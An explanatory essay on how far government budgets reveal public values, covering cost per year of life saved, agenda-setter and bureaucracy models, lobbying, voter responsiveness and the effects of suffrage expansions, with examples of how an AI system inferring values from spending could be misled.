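Loans can appear as negative spending. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* covers $1.9 trillion of new loans and guarantees, mostly for mortgages and students. Under the usual budget rules, they will save the government $15.3 billion over their lifetime. These rules value future repayments using the interest rate on government bonds, which investors regard as free of risk. A private lender would want extra compensation because many borrowers may default together in a recession. When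 CBO includes that compensation, the same loans cost $51.9 billion. How much the government appears to prioritize housing and students therefore depends partly on which accounting rule is used.

One-off entries also distort the figures. In September 2025 the administration recorded a $131 billion reduction in spending because a new law had changed the terms of student loans, so Ready and colleagues list student loan programmes at minus $86 billion for the year. Without that entry the figure would have been $45 billion.

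Regulation is the hardest tool to track, because companies and households bear most of the cost and few published rules include an estimate of that cost. An analyst can add tax breaks to the spending data, but has no complete record of regulatory costs to add.

### The price of a year of life

Many of these tools save lives, so comparing their cost per year of life saved can show whether a government's decisions are consistent. A government that cared only about years of life, and valued each at the same amount V, would adopt every measure that cost less than V per year saved and reject every measure that cost more. V would therefore be at least the cost per year saved of any measure it adopted, and at most that of any measure it rejected. The decisions are inconsistent if the government adopts one measure while rejecting another that costs less per year saved.

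Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected estimates for 587 measures in the United States in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). They took the estimates from published economic analyses, adjusted them to a common definition where they could, and calculated the net cost to society of each year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life. The median was $42,000 overall:

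| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2,800,000 |

The median toxin control thus cost about 147 times as much as the median medical measure. In a follow-up study of 185 measures, Tengs and John Graham concluded that moving money to the cheaper ones would save more lives at no extra cost. A summary by the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank, gives the example of controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus refining plants, which cost $2.8 million a year and prevented at most one death per decade, or $5.4 million per year of life saved.

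But a list of costs can include measures that a government never adopted. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected that the follow-up study seemed to reallocate money that nobody was spending, because it came from toxin controls that had never taken effect. She asked how the study had treated 79 such controls and reports that Tengs and Graham declined to provide basic information. In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, Tengs (2002) answered the criticisms and restated the finding. The objection matters even more for inferring values than for saving money, because only adopted measures can show that a government was willing to pay what they cost. If it rejected a control that cost $2.8 million per year of life, its decision suggests that it valued a year of life at less than that.

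Speed limits provide a clearer record of who chose what. In 1987 the federal government let states raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, the economists Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone studied the states that did. Drivers went about 4 percent faster, and fatality rates rose by roughly 35 percent. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death, which was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars at the average hourly wage.

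The states accepted the extra deaths in exchange for the time saved, so on this reasoning they valued a life at no more than $1.54 million. Ashenfelter and Greenstone also used differences between states to estimate the value itself. Their estimates were mostly below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

If a typical victim would have lived another 40 years, the limit is about $38,500 per year of life. This is close to the median for preventing injuries and about one seventieth of the median for toxin controls. The limit also depends on what state officials believed. If they had expected only a third as many extra deaths, or 375,000 hours per death, the limit would be about $4.6 million per life.

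### Incoherent values or separate decisions?

Mistaken beliefs could explain some of the spread in cost per life saved. A regulator who deliberately assumes the worst about a chemical may expect a ban to save ten times as many people as it does. A later analyst would then find that the ban cost ten times as much per life saved as the regulator expected.

Spending per year of life saved could also vary because different bodies make their decisions separately. The Environmental Protection Agency, a state highway department and a hospital have different budgets and follow different laws. The Clean Air Act, for example, bars the agency from considering costs when it sets national limits on common pollutants. Each body might make sensible choices under its own rules without anyone comparing a year of life saved by cleaner air with one saved by a slower road. The resulting differences in spending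 would show a lack of coordination, which can happen even when everyone agrees on what a life is worth.

An analyst could call the values themselves incoherent only after showing the same people both costs and finding that they stood by both decisions but could not give a reason. Neither the list of 587 measures nor the speed limit study tested this.

A society could pay more to prevent some deaths than others and still have consistent values. Many people dread cancer more than a car crash, or think it unfair for a factory's neighbours to bear a risk they did not choose while someone else profits from it. Toxin controls also prevent illness and protect wildlife, and the cost per year of life saved does not include these benefits.

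As this reply argues, analysts should not assume a single price for every year of life, but the theory becomes harder to test without one. If analysts can weight each kind of risk separately, almost any set of decisions will look consistent. Surveys can limit the size of those weights. In *Assessing Whether There Is a Cancer Premium for the Value of a Statistical Life* (2014), Kip Viscusi, Joel Huber and Jason Bell asked a national sample of Americans to value reductions in cancer risk. The answers implied a value about 21 percent higher than the usual estimates for sudden deaths. Even if 90 percent of the benefit of a typical toxin control had nothing to do with preventing deaths, the remaining cost per year of life would be $280,000, almost 15 times the median for medicine. A 21 percent premium explains very little of that difference, and most of it is more likely due to mistaken beliefs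 and decisions that nobody compared.

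## Whose interests shape the budget?

Officials who faithfully carried out the public's values would still change the budget when prices rose or a flood got their attention. Real politicians and officials also want to win elections, enlarge their programmes and raise money for campaigns. Competition for votes can still make them spend the way voters want, but only under conditions that most budgets don't meet.

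### The middle voter

Suppose five residents of a town vote on its school budget, and their preferred amounts are $20 million, $60 million, $100 million, $110 million and $120 million. In a head-to-head vote, $100 million beats any other amount. The middle resident and the two who want more will vote for it over any smaller budget, and the middle resident and the two who want less will vote for it over any larger one. Two candidates who care only about winning will therefore both end up promising $100 million. Economists call this the median voter theorem.

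The theorem applies when a vote concerns a single amount and each voter has one favourite, liking other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. Everybody has to vote for the option they prefer, and the options have to compete freely, so that somebody will propose $100 million if it can win. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) point out in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* that economists usually justify this last condition by imagining two candidates competing for office. If the vote covers several subjects at once, there may be no package that beats every other.

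This is the best case for inferring values from spending, but the budget still shows only what one voter wants. If the two residents who favour the most spending wanted $300 million and $900 million instead, the average preferred amount would rise from $82 million to $276 million, but the town would still spend $100 million. The vote also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, which an analyst needs to know to estimate welfare weights. The two residents who want less spending might lose their homes if taxes rose, while the others might only want newer classrooms, and the result would be the same. The middle voter may also be richer than the middle citizen, since some people don't vote.

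### Who writes the proposal

Romer and Rosenthal analysed what happens when only one body may make a proposal. Suppose the school board writes the budget, residents can only accept or reject it, and the law sets spending at $60 million if they reject it. The board wants as much money as it can get. The middle resident wants $100 million and would be equally unhappy with $60 million or $140 million. That resident will accept anything up to $140 million, so the board can propose $140 million and get it approved.

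If the other residents' preferences are symmetric too, the largest budget that can pass depends on the fallback as follows:

| Spending if voters say no | Largest budget that can pass |
|---|---|
| $0 | $200 million |
| $60 million | $140 million |
| $90 million | $110 million |
| $100 million | $100 million |

The less money schools get if voters reject the board's proposal, the larger the budget voters will accept. If this fallback is above $100 million, the board can't get a majority for anything larger, so it keeps the fallback. Under free competition, spending would be $100 million in every row.

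The board need not be greedy, since Romer and Rosenthal's typical proposer is a school superintendent who may sincerely believe that the town needs better schools. They also show that letting officials raise some tax without a vote can leave voters better off, because officials have a stronger threat when rejecting their proposal would leave no budget at all. For the same reason, they doubted a reform popular in the 1970s that would have required the budgets of US federal programmes to be justified from zero every few years. If a legislature is unwilling to let a programme close, starting from zero may help the agency that runs it.

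Their other example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. A standard cost-benefit analysis would lead to the same size of new bridge whatever the condition of the old one. But when the department controls the proposal, voters will approve a more expensive bridge if the old one is in bad repair. An observer could easily and wrongly conclude that these voters value bridges more.

### School budgets in Oregon

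Oregon was a good place to test the theory because the fallback depended little on what current voters wanted. State law based it on each district's spending in 1916, increased by 6 percent a year. By 1971 each dollar of that base had grown to about $25, but a district with no base in 1916 still had a fallback of zero. Many districts could not run their schools on the fallback alone, and in some a failed vote closed the schools for months.

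Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. They estimated that schools needed about $211 per student to stay open. Districts whose fallback budget was just below that level proposed budgets about 14 percent higher than districts just above it. This fits the theory, in which the threat of closure makes voters accept larger budgets. Above $211, however, a higher fallback went with somewhat higher proposals, which the simple version of the theory rules out. Romer and Rosenthal had argued that the relationship could be positive or negative when officials are unsure who will vote.

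Most boards changed their requests little after losing a vote. In the 42 districts that rejected the first proposal, 16 boards resubmitted the same budget, three asked for more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2 percent. All 42 districts eventually passed a budget, four of them on the fourth try.

The districts also received state aid, which averaged $229 per student, and Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters behaved as if this money did not exist. Each dollar of aid added a dollar to school spending, with no cut in local taxes. The aid made proposed budgets about 30 percent larger on average. So a majority could approve a budget that included a large sum most voters had not taken into account.

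From 1987 to 1990 Oregon changed the rule so that the fallback was at least equal to the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited the boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. The rule change provides stronger evidence than a comparison between districts, whose voters may also have had different tastes in schools.

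### Agencies that want to grow

Agencies can have a similar advantage over legislatures. *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968) describes officials who try to make their agency's budget as large as possible because their salary, reputation and power all increase with it. Even a public-spirited official has reason to want more money. The agency offers the legislature a year's output for a lump sum, which the legislature must accept or reject as a whole, and only the agency knows what the output costs.

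Suppose q units of a service are worth $(10q − q²) million to the public and each unit costs $6 million. The table shows the result for different outputs.

| Units | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

The public gains most from two units, because the marginal benefit at output q is 10 − 2q, which equals the unit cost of 6 when q is 2. But if the alternative is no service at all, the legislature has no reason to refuse four units for 24, since their total benefit is also 24. The agency therefore produces four units, which doubles its budget and uses up the whole net benefit. It can't go further, because a fifth unit would raise the cost to 30 and the benefit to only 25.

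A cheaper service can lead to waste instead. If each unit cost 4, the agency would produce five units, collect the full 25 they are worth and spend 20 producing them. The other 5 might pay for extra staff or nicer offices.

In the model, the legislature is strangely passive. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected that legislators choose how to oversee an agency, and that this choice matters more than how large a budget the agency wants. For example, the legislature could pay a fixed price per unit instead of a lump sum, and decide for itself how many units to buy. At a price of 6 it buys two units, and the agency gets 12. If the agency claims a unit costs 7, the legislature buys only one and a half, and the agency's budget falls to 10.5. So the agency has no reason to exaggerate its costs, and output returns to the best level.

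This solution works only if the committee overseeing the agency wants what the whole legislature wants. A farm committee full of members from farming districts may prefer the larger budget. Miller and Moe conclude that legislatures, not agencies, are mainly to blame when government grows too large. Whichever is to blame, the budget would overstate how much the public values the service.

Survey evidence also casts doubt on the idea that officials want their own budgets to grow. In 1996 and 1997 the political scientist Julie Dolan surveyed the public and the most senior career officials in the US government about 15 programmes. Government Executive (2002) reported that 47 percent of the public wanted to spend more on Social Security, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the officials. Officials at the health department wanted to spend less than the public did on health care and AIDS research,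 which their own department handled. These answers conflict with Niskanen's view that officials seek larger budgets, though officials may not act on what they say in a survey when their own budget is up for review.

The officials wanted more spending than the public on only two subjects, the environment and foreign aid. Dolan noted that officials know more than the public about how much the government already spends. Since Americans greatly overestimate spending on foreign aid, the gap on that subject may reflect what the two groups believed about the budget more than how much they cared about foreigners.

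Spending can also change after the legislature has voted. In a Niskanen Center interview, the researcher Kevin Angell describes comparing what Congress appropriated with what agencies spent. Presidents have long shifted money towards their own preferences, for example by not spending funds they did not request. The aid cuts of 2025 were an extreme case of this, but it also happens in ordinary years.

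### What a contribution buys

The standard model of lobbying comes from research on trade. In Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, industries offer politicians contributions in return for tariffs, and the politicians care about both the contributions and the welfare of voters. The government tries to make this sum as large as possible:

G = C + a × W

*C* is total contributions, *W* is the total welfare of the population measured in money, and *a* sets how much the government cares about welfare. An organised industry is willing to raise its contribution by a dollar for every extra dollar a policy brings its members. The government counts that dollar once as a contribution and *a* times as welfare, so it gives members of organised groups a weight of 1 + *a* and everyone else a weight of *a*.

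The next table shows how much favouritism this produces. The last column shows how much harm to everyone else the government would accept to give an organised industry $10 million.

| Value of a | Weight of organised groups relative to others | Largest acceptable cost to others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | $20.0 million |
| 3 | 1.33 | $13.3 million |
| 50 | 1.02 | $10.2 million |

The favouritism depends on some people being organised while others are not. If every citizen belonged to a lobby, they would all have the same weight and the favouritism would disappear.

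Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, estimated *a*, the weight a government puts on welfare relative to contributions, from American import barriers other than tariffs, such as quotas, in 1983. The model predicts that an organised industry will get more protection if it produces a lot compared with imports, because its owners gain a great deal and the rest of the economy loses little. It predicts the opposite for unorganised industries. The data clearly fitted the prediction for unorganised industries and weakly fitted the one for organised industries. The estimated weights were about 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions, which makes *a* about 49. An earlier version of the paper put it between 50 and 88. On these estimates, a dollar for an organised industry counted for only about 1 to 2 percent more than a dollar for anyone else.

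Dutoit, Grether and Olarreaga found that contributions in India had a third as much weight as welfare, as in the middle row of the table. They considered this more plausible than the American figures.

There is reason to distrust the American estimate. In *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006) simulated a government that protects organised industries whenever imports surge, without weighing contributions against welfare. The usual test still produced estimates that seemed to support the lobbying model. If the test can appear to support the model for a government that doesn't follow it, the resulting value of *a* is hard to interpret.

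### Tariffs without a model of politics

*Why is Trade Not Free?* (Adão, Costinot and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by not modelling the lobbying. It applies the inverse-optimum method to US tariffs in 2017. It first estimates how imports of each product affect the earnings of workers in each industry and state. If tariffs tend to be high on products whose import would hurt a group, that group gets a high welfare weight. The method assumes only that no change in tariffs could have made some Americans better off without making others worse off, and that the government's other reasons for tariffs are unrelated to who gains.

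A dollar for a worker at the 99th percentile counted as much as $1.91 for one at the 10th percentile. The clothing, textile and metal industries had the highest weights. Workers in industries that lobby heavily on trade gained almost $5,000 each per year from this favouritism, while their industries spent less than $100 per worker on lobbying.

These figures fit badly with an *a* of 49. In Grossman and Helpman's model, a lobby has to pay politicians *a* times the loss its policy causes in total welfare. If the lobby paid $100 per worker in all, the net loss to the country could be at most about $2 per worker, which is very little for a policy that moves $5,000. Either politicians care much less about total welfare than the earlier estimate implies, or something other than money wins the protection. Textile workers, for instance, may get sympathy because imports have closed so many mills.

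A 2026 version of the study, described in Chicago Booth's *Which Sectors Have Benefited from Tariffs?*, attributes about a fifth of the variation in gains and losses from the tariffs to lobbying. It found no significant advantage for people in swing states, where presidential candidates have the most reason to try to win votes. So the tariffs favoured certain groups, but neither lobbying nor the electoral map explains most of the difference.

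Lobbying for spending may work differently from lobbying over tariffs, which are taxes. In *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (2006), John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman studied grants that Congress set aside for particular universities. Each dollar of lobbying returned roughly $11 to $17 to a university whose senator sat on the Senate committee that allocates spending, and $20 to $36 to one whose representative sat on the equivalent House committee. Universities without a senator or representative on these committees got almost nothing in return.

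Lobbying can earn large returns without having much influence, though. Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) estimates that lobbying changed a US energy bill's chance of passing by very little but earned an average return of over 130 percent. If a bill is worth $1 billion to an industry, raising its chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1 million.

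Some political thinkers have defended lobbying because it reflects how strongly people want something, which majority voting leaves out. The idea goes back to the political scientist Arthur Bentley. As an Independent Institute article explains it, if two people badly want something and three are mildly against it, pressure groups let the two win. On this view, a budget shaped by lobbies could be better evidence of a society's values than one chosen by the middle voter. But a lobby's effort also depends on its members' money and how easily they can organise, so a billionaire with a mild preference can contribute more than a poor family with a desperate one.

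### Small groups and visible favours

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some groups organise and others don't. Lobbying has the same free-rider problem as foreign aid, since members benefit even if they leave the work to others. The problem is smaller in a small group where each member has a lot to gain. The textbook *International Trade Theory and Policy* gives the example of a textile tariff that benefits 100 firms. If each firm gains $100,000 a year while 10 million shoppers lose $1.50 each, the country loses $5 million overall, but each shopper has little reason to write to a legislator.

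Millions of people may care about the poor abroad, but each has little to gain personally from a larger aid budget, and the recipients can't vote. Wheat farmers who sell their surplus to the government for food aid have a financial interest in the program and a representative in Congress. An AI system that assumed political effort reflected concern would infer that Americans cared more about wheat prices than about hunger.

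Legislators also favour projects in their own districts. Suppose a country has 100 districts of equal size, and a $10 million project would bring $2 million of benefits to one of them. The district's share of the cost is $100,000, so its legislator wants the project. If all 100 legislators agree to support one another's projects, every district pays $10 million in tax for $2 million of benefits. Each legislator served their own voters faithfully, but the voters would have been better off without any of the projects.

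Voters can also reward the wrong spending. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county results in US presidential elections with government spending on disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had paid for relief after a disaster, but not where it had paid to prepare for one. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. A politician who wants votes will therefore spend too little on preparation.

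People probably don't prefer being rescued to being safe. Voters can easily see who sent a relief cheque, but they don't notice the flood that a levee prevented. Some may sincerely feel that helping a victim matters more than protecting a stranger who might never be harmed, but they would have to feel this very strongly to justify giving up $15 of protection for $1 of relief. Although politicians respond closely to votes here, their spending is still a poor guide to what voters want for themselves.

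### Mistaking influence for values

Now suppose an AI system learns from budgets and assumes that the government faithfully does what the public wants. It knows what each policy achieves, so none of its mistakes come from bad forecasts. This is what it would conclude from the examples above:

| Observed decision | The system's conclusion | What produced the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Voters approve $140 million for schools | The middle voter wants $140 million | The middle voter wants $100 million and feared getting $60 million |
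| An agency produces four units, where the last bit of output costs three times what it is worth | The public gives this service three times the normal weight | The agency made a take-it-or-leave-it offer |
| The government gives an industry $10 million at a cost of $20 million to others | People in that industry count twice as much | The industry paid contributions, and a was 1 |
| The government pays for relief but not for preparation worth 15 times as much | A dollar of help after a disaster matters as much as $15 of prevention | Voters noticed the relief |

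In each case, the system mistakes somebody's power or voters' inattention for a value the public holds. Its conclusions fit the spending perfectly, so it could not detect the error from the budget alone.

An AI system could do better if it knew the rules. In the school example, the middle voter's favourite budget lies halfway between the approved budget and the fallback, so the system could recover it by averaging $140 million and $60 million. This works only if the board asks for as much as it can get and voters' preferences are symmetric, and Oregon's boards did not follow the simple theory above the closure level. Even a rough correction would be better than none, because a system that ignored a rule like Oregon's safety net, which made large budgets harder to win, could wrongly infer that parents had come to care less about their children's education.

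## How closely does spending follow what citizens want?

Lobbies, agencies and fallback rules can all push a budget away from what voters want, but elected governments still have to face those voters at elections. When the public asks for more spending on something, governments often provide it, and when a new group gains the vote, spending tends to shift towards that group. Budgets therefore contain some information about what citizens want, though how much depends on the subject and on which citizens have power.

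### The public as a thermostat

In the 1990s the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off once it is warm enough. In this model, people ask for more spending when the government spends less than they want, and they stop asking as the government catches up.

Let P be actual spending on a programme, P* the level the public prefers, and R the public's relative preference, meaning how much more or less it wants than it now gets:

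R = P* − P

Surveys rarely ask people for P* in dollars. They ask whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount, and researchers take the balance of answers as a measure of R. The model then has two equations, one for the public and one for the government:

R = a − (b × P) + (c × W)

change in P = d + (g × last year's R) + (h × G)

W stands for anything else that affects what people want, such as a foreign threat in the case of defence, and G for the party in power. The other letters are numbers that researchers estimate from the data. If b is positive, people ask for less spending after it rises, which suggests that they noticed the increase. If g is positive, the government spends more after people ask for more.

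Suppose a town's residents always want to spend $100 million on schools, and each year the council closes half of the gap.

| Year | Spending | What residents want | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 million | $100 million | $40 million more |
| 2 | $80 million | $100 million | $20 million more |
| 3 | $90 million | $100 million | $10 million more |
| 4 | $95 million | $100 million | $5 million more |

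The residents' wishes were the same in all four years. But someone who looked only at the accounts would think the town had come to value schools 58 percent more, and from the polls alone they would think that support for schools had almost disappeared.

Wlezien and Stuart Soroka tested the model on the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010) and found both kinds of response in all three countries. The British public reacted more strongly to changes in spending than the publics of the US and Canada, federal countries where it is harder to tell which level of government is responsible for a programme. The US government reacted more strongly to the public than the British government did, and Soroka and Wlezien suggest that a separately elected legislature helps to keep a president responsive to the public between elections. British governments also tended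 to adjust social spending as a whole, so differences between, say, health and education in a British budget are weaker evidence of what people wanted for each.

The evidence was strongest for defence and large domestic programmes such as health and welfare, and weaker for subjects that get less attention. Most people don't read budgets, but in the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Soroka and Wlezien explain that news coverage gives a good signal of which way spending is heading, and that the whole public responds to it, not just the best informed. The model only works if that signal is roughly right, so it is unlikely to fit foreign aid, where Americans badly misjudge how much the government spends.

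### Why the preferred level stays hidden

A government can follow every change in public opinion and still spend the wrong amount. Suppose the residents still want $100 million for schools, but a lobby wins an extra $5 million every year whatever they think, and the council closes only a quarter of the gap:

change in spending = $5 million + (0.25 × R)

Spending stops changing when R is −$20 million, because the pressure from residents then exactly cancels the pressure from the lobby. The town settles at $120 million. If residents later want $110 million, spending will settle at $130 million. A researcher who studied only the changes would find that spending eventually rises by one dollar for every extra dollar residents want. The researcher might conclude that the council follows residents' wishes perfectly, even though it is overspending by $20 million both times spending settles.

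Residents of a town that spends more than they want may not say so in a poll, because the usual questions don't mention taxes and many people will ask for more of anything that seems free. The balance of answers can show that demand has risen since last year without showing how many dollars of spending residents would consider about right. Welfare weights depend on the level of spending, so the thermostat evidence is less helpful for estimating them than it first appears.

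### When more people can vote

Polls and spending may also move together because the same events affect both. Changes in who can vote provide a cleaner test, since they alter the pressure on politicians but not what the population as a whole wants.

American states gave women the vote at different times before the Nineteenth Amendment extended it to the whole country in 1920. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) used these dates to study public health. Legislators' votes changed immediately after suffrage laws passed, and local health spending suddenly rose by roughly a third. The money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns, and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. States did not adopt suffrage at random, and the ones that moved first may have been changing in other ways. But a slow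 change in attitudes would not explain such sudden increases, and the decline was in deaths from infectious diseases that better hygiene can prevent.

Women presumably cared about their children's health before they could vote, but an analyst who inferred American values from the budgets of that time would have missed much of that concern. Later budgets had omissions too. *Municipal Housekeeping* attributes up to a third of the rise in public school spending between 1920 and 1940 to women's suffrage, but most Black southerners still could not vote, and spending on white schools rose far more than spending on Black ones. An analyst would infer from those budgets that southerners cared much more about white children's education than about Black children's. That may have been true of the electorate, but it would poorly describe a population that included millions of Black parents.

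The Voting Rights Act of 1965 removed literacy tests, one of the main obstacles that officials used to keep Black citizens off the electoral rolls. The NBER's summary of *Valuing the Vote* (2012) reports that the act ended these tests in seven of the eleven southern states. Fewer than 8 percent of Black residents in Mississippi were registered just before the act, but by 1967 more than 50 percent were registered in every southern state.

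Cascio and Washington's *Valuing the Vote* (2012) examined the money that states passed on to their counties over a 20-year period. Counties with many Black residents might have received more after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 for reasons other than the end of literacy tests, such as federal pressure on the whole South. To allow for this, the economists combined three comparisons: before and after the act, between counties with larger and smaller Black populations, and between states where it ended literacy tests and southern states that had none. Both turnout and state transfers rose more in heavily Black counties where a test had ended. Transfers per person rose by 0.57 percent for each percentage point of Black population, according to Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015), or about 16 percent for a county where 29 percent of residents were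 Black. A 1 percent rise in turnout went with a rise of roughly 1 percent in transfers.

### Brazil's voting machines

In the 1990s Brazil changed who could cast a valid vote without changing who was legally allowed to vote. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara 2015) describes paper ballots on which people had to write a candidate's name or number. In 1998 a voter in São Paulo had to choose one of 1,265 candidates for the state legislature, as well as candidates for four other offices. Almost a quarter of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note, and officials threw out large numbers of blank or incorrect ballots. The electronic machines that replaced the paper ballots had a telephone-style keypad, showed a photograph of the chosen candidate and warned voters who typed an invalid number.

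In 1998, Brazil did not have enough electronic voting machines for everyone, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. Municipalities just above and just below that line should otherwise be much alike. Fujiwara found that the machines reduced uncounted votes for state legislators by more than 10 percent of turnout, with larger effects where more people were illiterate. Left-wing parties also gained votes.

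State governments, however, cover municipalities on both sides of the line, so Fujiwara needed another method to study spending. In a state where 80 percent of voters lived in the larger municipalities, most people switched to machines in 1998. In a state where only 30 percent did, most switched in 2002, when every municipality got them. If the machines affected spending, it should change more after 1998 in the first state and after 2002 in the second. Health spending followed this pattern, as did prenatal visits and birthweight. Another cause could explain the results only if it favoured one group of states for four years and the other for the next four.

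Fujiwara estimates that counting the votes of about a tenth of the electorate raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points and health spending by 34 percent over eight years. Poorer Brazilians rely on public clinics, while richer ones often pay for private care. Among uneducated mothers, the share who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and underweight births became less common. Fujiwara found no such improvement among more educated mothers. Spending by municipal governments, whose elections followed a different schedule, did not show the pattern.

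Brazilians wanted much the same things as before, but more of their ballots counted. There is no reason to think they came to care a third more about health. The case partly supports inferring values from spending, because the money moved towards what the newly counted voters needed. But it also means that earlier budgets reflected the wishes of people who could fill in a difficult form.

### When a woman leads the council

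A 1993 amendment to India's constitution changed who led village councils without changing the electorate. It required states to reserve a third of council head positions for women. Officials listed the councils by an old administrative number and reserved every third one, so the choice was effectively random. In *Women as Policy Makers*, Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) surveyed 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan and compared what reserved and unreserved councils had built or repaired.

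The study measured what villagers wanted by the formal requests that women and men had brought to the council in the previous six months. The table shows each subject's share of requests about public works, then the results in councils with and without the reservation.

| Place and subject | Women's requests | Men's requests | Reserved for a woman | Not reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Bengal, drinking water | 31% | 17% | 23.8 new or repaired facilities per village | 14.7 |
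| West Bengal, roads | 31% | 25% | 41% of villages with good roads | 23% |
| Rajasthan, drinking water | 54% | 43% | 7.3 new or repaired facilities per village | 4.7 |
| Rajasthan, roads | 13% | 23% | 90% of villages with good roads | 98% |

The evidence on roads is the most persuasive. Women asked for roads more often than men did in West Bengal, where road building gave women work, and less often in Rajasthan, where men travelled to find jobs. Women leaders provided better roads in West Bengal and worse ones in Rajasthan, so a general tendency among women leaders to favour or neglect roads can't explain the results. Irrigation didn't fit the pattern, because men in West Bengal asked for it five times as often as women did, yet it was about the same in both kinds of council.

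If the median voter theorem applied, the leader's sex would not matter. Chattopadhyay and Duflo also found that women leaders did not respond more than men to the particular complaints of women in each village. The women leaders seem to have followed their own priorities, which happened to resemble those of other women. An analyst who calculated from spending how much villagers value clean water would get a higher figure for councils reserved for women, even though the villagers were no different and only a council's position on a list determined who could lead it.

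### How often policy matches the majority

Even if spending responds to voters, they may not often get what they want. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public opinion in each US state on 39 policies in areas such as health care, education and law enforcement. States were much more likely to have a policy if more of their residents supported it. Yet state policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, as often as it would by chance.

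These findings are compatible. Suppose 55 percent of people in one state support a policy, 65 percent in a second and 75 percent in a third, and a state adopts the policy only when support passes 70 percent. Only the third state, where support is highest, adopts it. Policy has responded to opinion, but two of the three majorities did not get their way. An AI system could learn from such data which state likes the policy most, but it would be wrong about what most people want in the other two.

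Lax and Phillips found that state policy matches public opinion more often on subjects that attract more attention. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* confirms the overall mismatch with newer data, but finds some improvement on seven prominent questions about health and immigration. States were more likely to change a policy to suit a majority when it was large. The New Republic's *How Republicans Get Away With Fleecing Their Own Voters* cites figures showing that policy matched public opinion 77 percent of the time where Democrats controlled the whole state government, 65 percent where control was divided and 53 percent where Republicans controlled it. These figures depend on which policies the researchers include, and a list with more questions on which the public leans right could produce a different ranking.

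Most of this research concerns laws that a state either has or lacks, such as those on abortion or gay rights. Barnes, Blumenau and Lauderdale point out in *Measuring Attitudes towards Public Spending using a Multivariate Tax Summary Experiment* that the research reveals little about spending, because few surveys measure how much people want the government to spend on each area. We therefore can't assume that the match rate of one half for laws also applies to budgets.

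### Does policy follow the rich?

Much of the debate about whose views shape policy started with a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They compared answers to nearly 1,800 American survey questions about proposed policies with what the government later did, and put the views of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups into one statistical model. When the three disagreed, affluent people and interest groups had a substantial influence on policy, while average citizens had "little or no independent influence".

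Critics replied that the affluent and the middle class seldom disagree. Winship's *There Are Really Few Disagreements Between Classes* notes a correlation of 0.78 between the two groups' views in the Gilens and Page data, where 1 would mean that their views always rose and fell together. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the Rich Win?* found that one group favoured a change and the other opposed it on about one policy in ten. The affluent won 53 percent of those disagreements.

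When two groups have very similar views, it is hard to separate their influence with a statistical model. Such models also tend to overstate the influence of the group whose views the surveys measure more accurately. Richer people usually know more about politics and give more consistent answers, so they could appear to have all the influence even if the government responded equally to everyone's views.

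Gilens wrote that if ordinary people get what they want only because the rich want it too, the result is a "pale, counterfeit, simulacrum of democracy". That is a strong objection to relying on such agreement if the question is whether citizens govern themselves. It matters less to an analyst who wants to know what citizens value, since a policy that matches their wishes is accurate evidence whatever caused it. But the match lasts only while the two groups agree, and a budget doesn't show when they no longer do.

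Rich and poor people may also agree less than the critics suggest. Gilens argued in an earlier exchange that survey questions about spending make the two groups look more alike than they are on policy in general. Spending questions are the relevant ones for budgets, but a rich person and a poor person can both answer "more" and have very different amounts in mind.

Elkjær and Klitgaard (2021), in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies. Overall, policy reflected the preferences of the rich better than those of others, but the results varied widely. The gap was much larger when researchers put several income groups into one model than when they modeled each group separately. It was no larger for economic policy than for other subjects, even though the rich have the most to gain from influencing economic policy. It was also smaller in the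 United States than in other rich democracies, even though American campaigns are expensive and privately funded. These last two patterns suggest a more general cause than the rich buying influence, such as lower turnout among the poor or less accurate measurement of their views.

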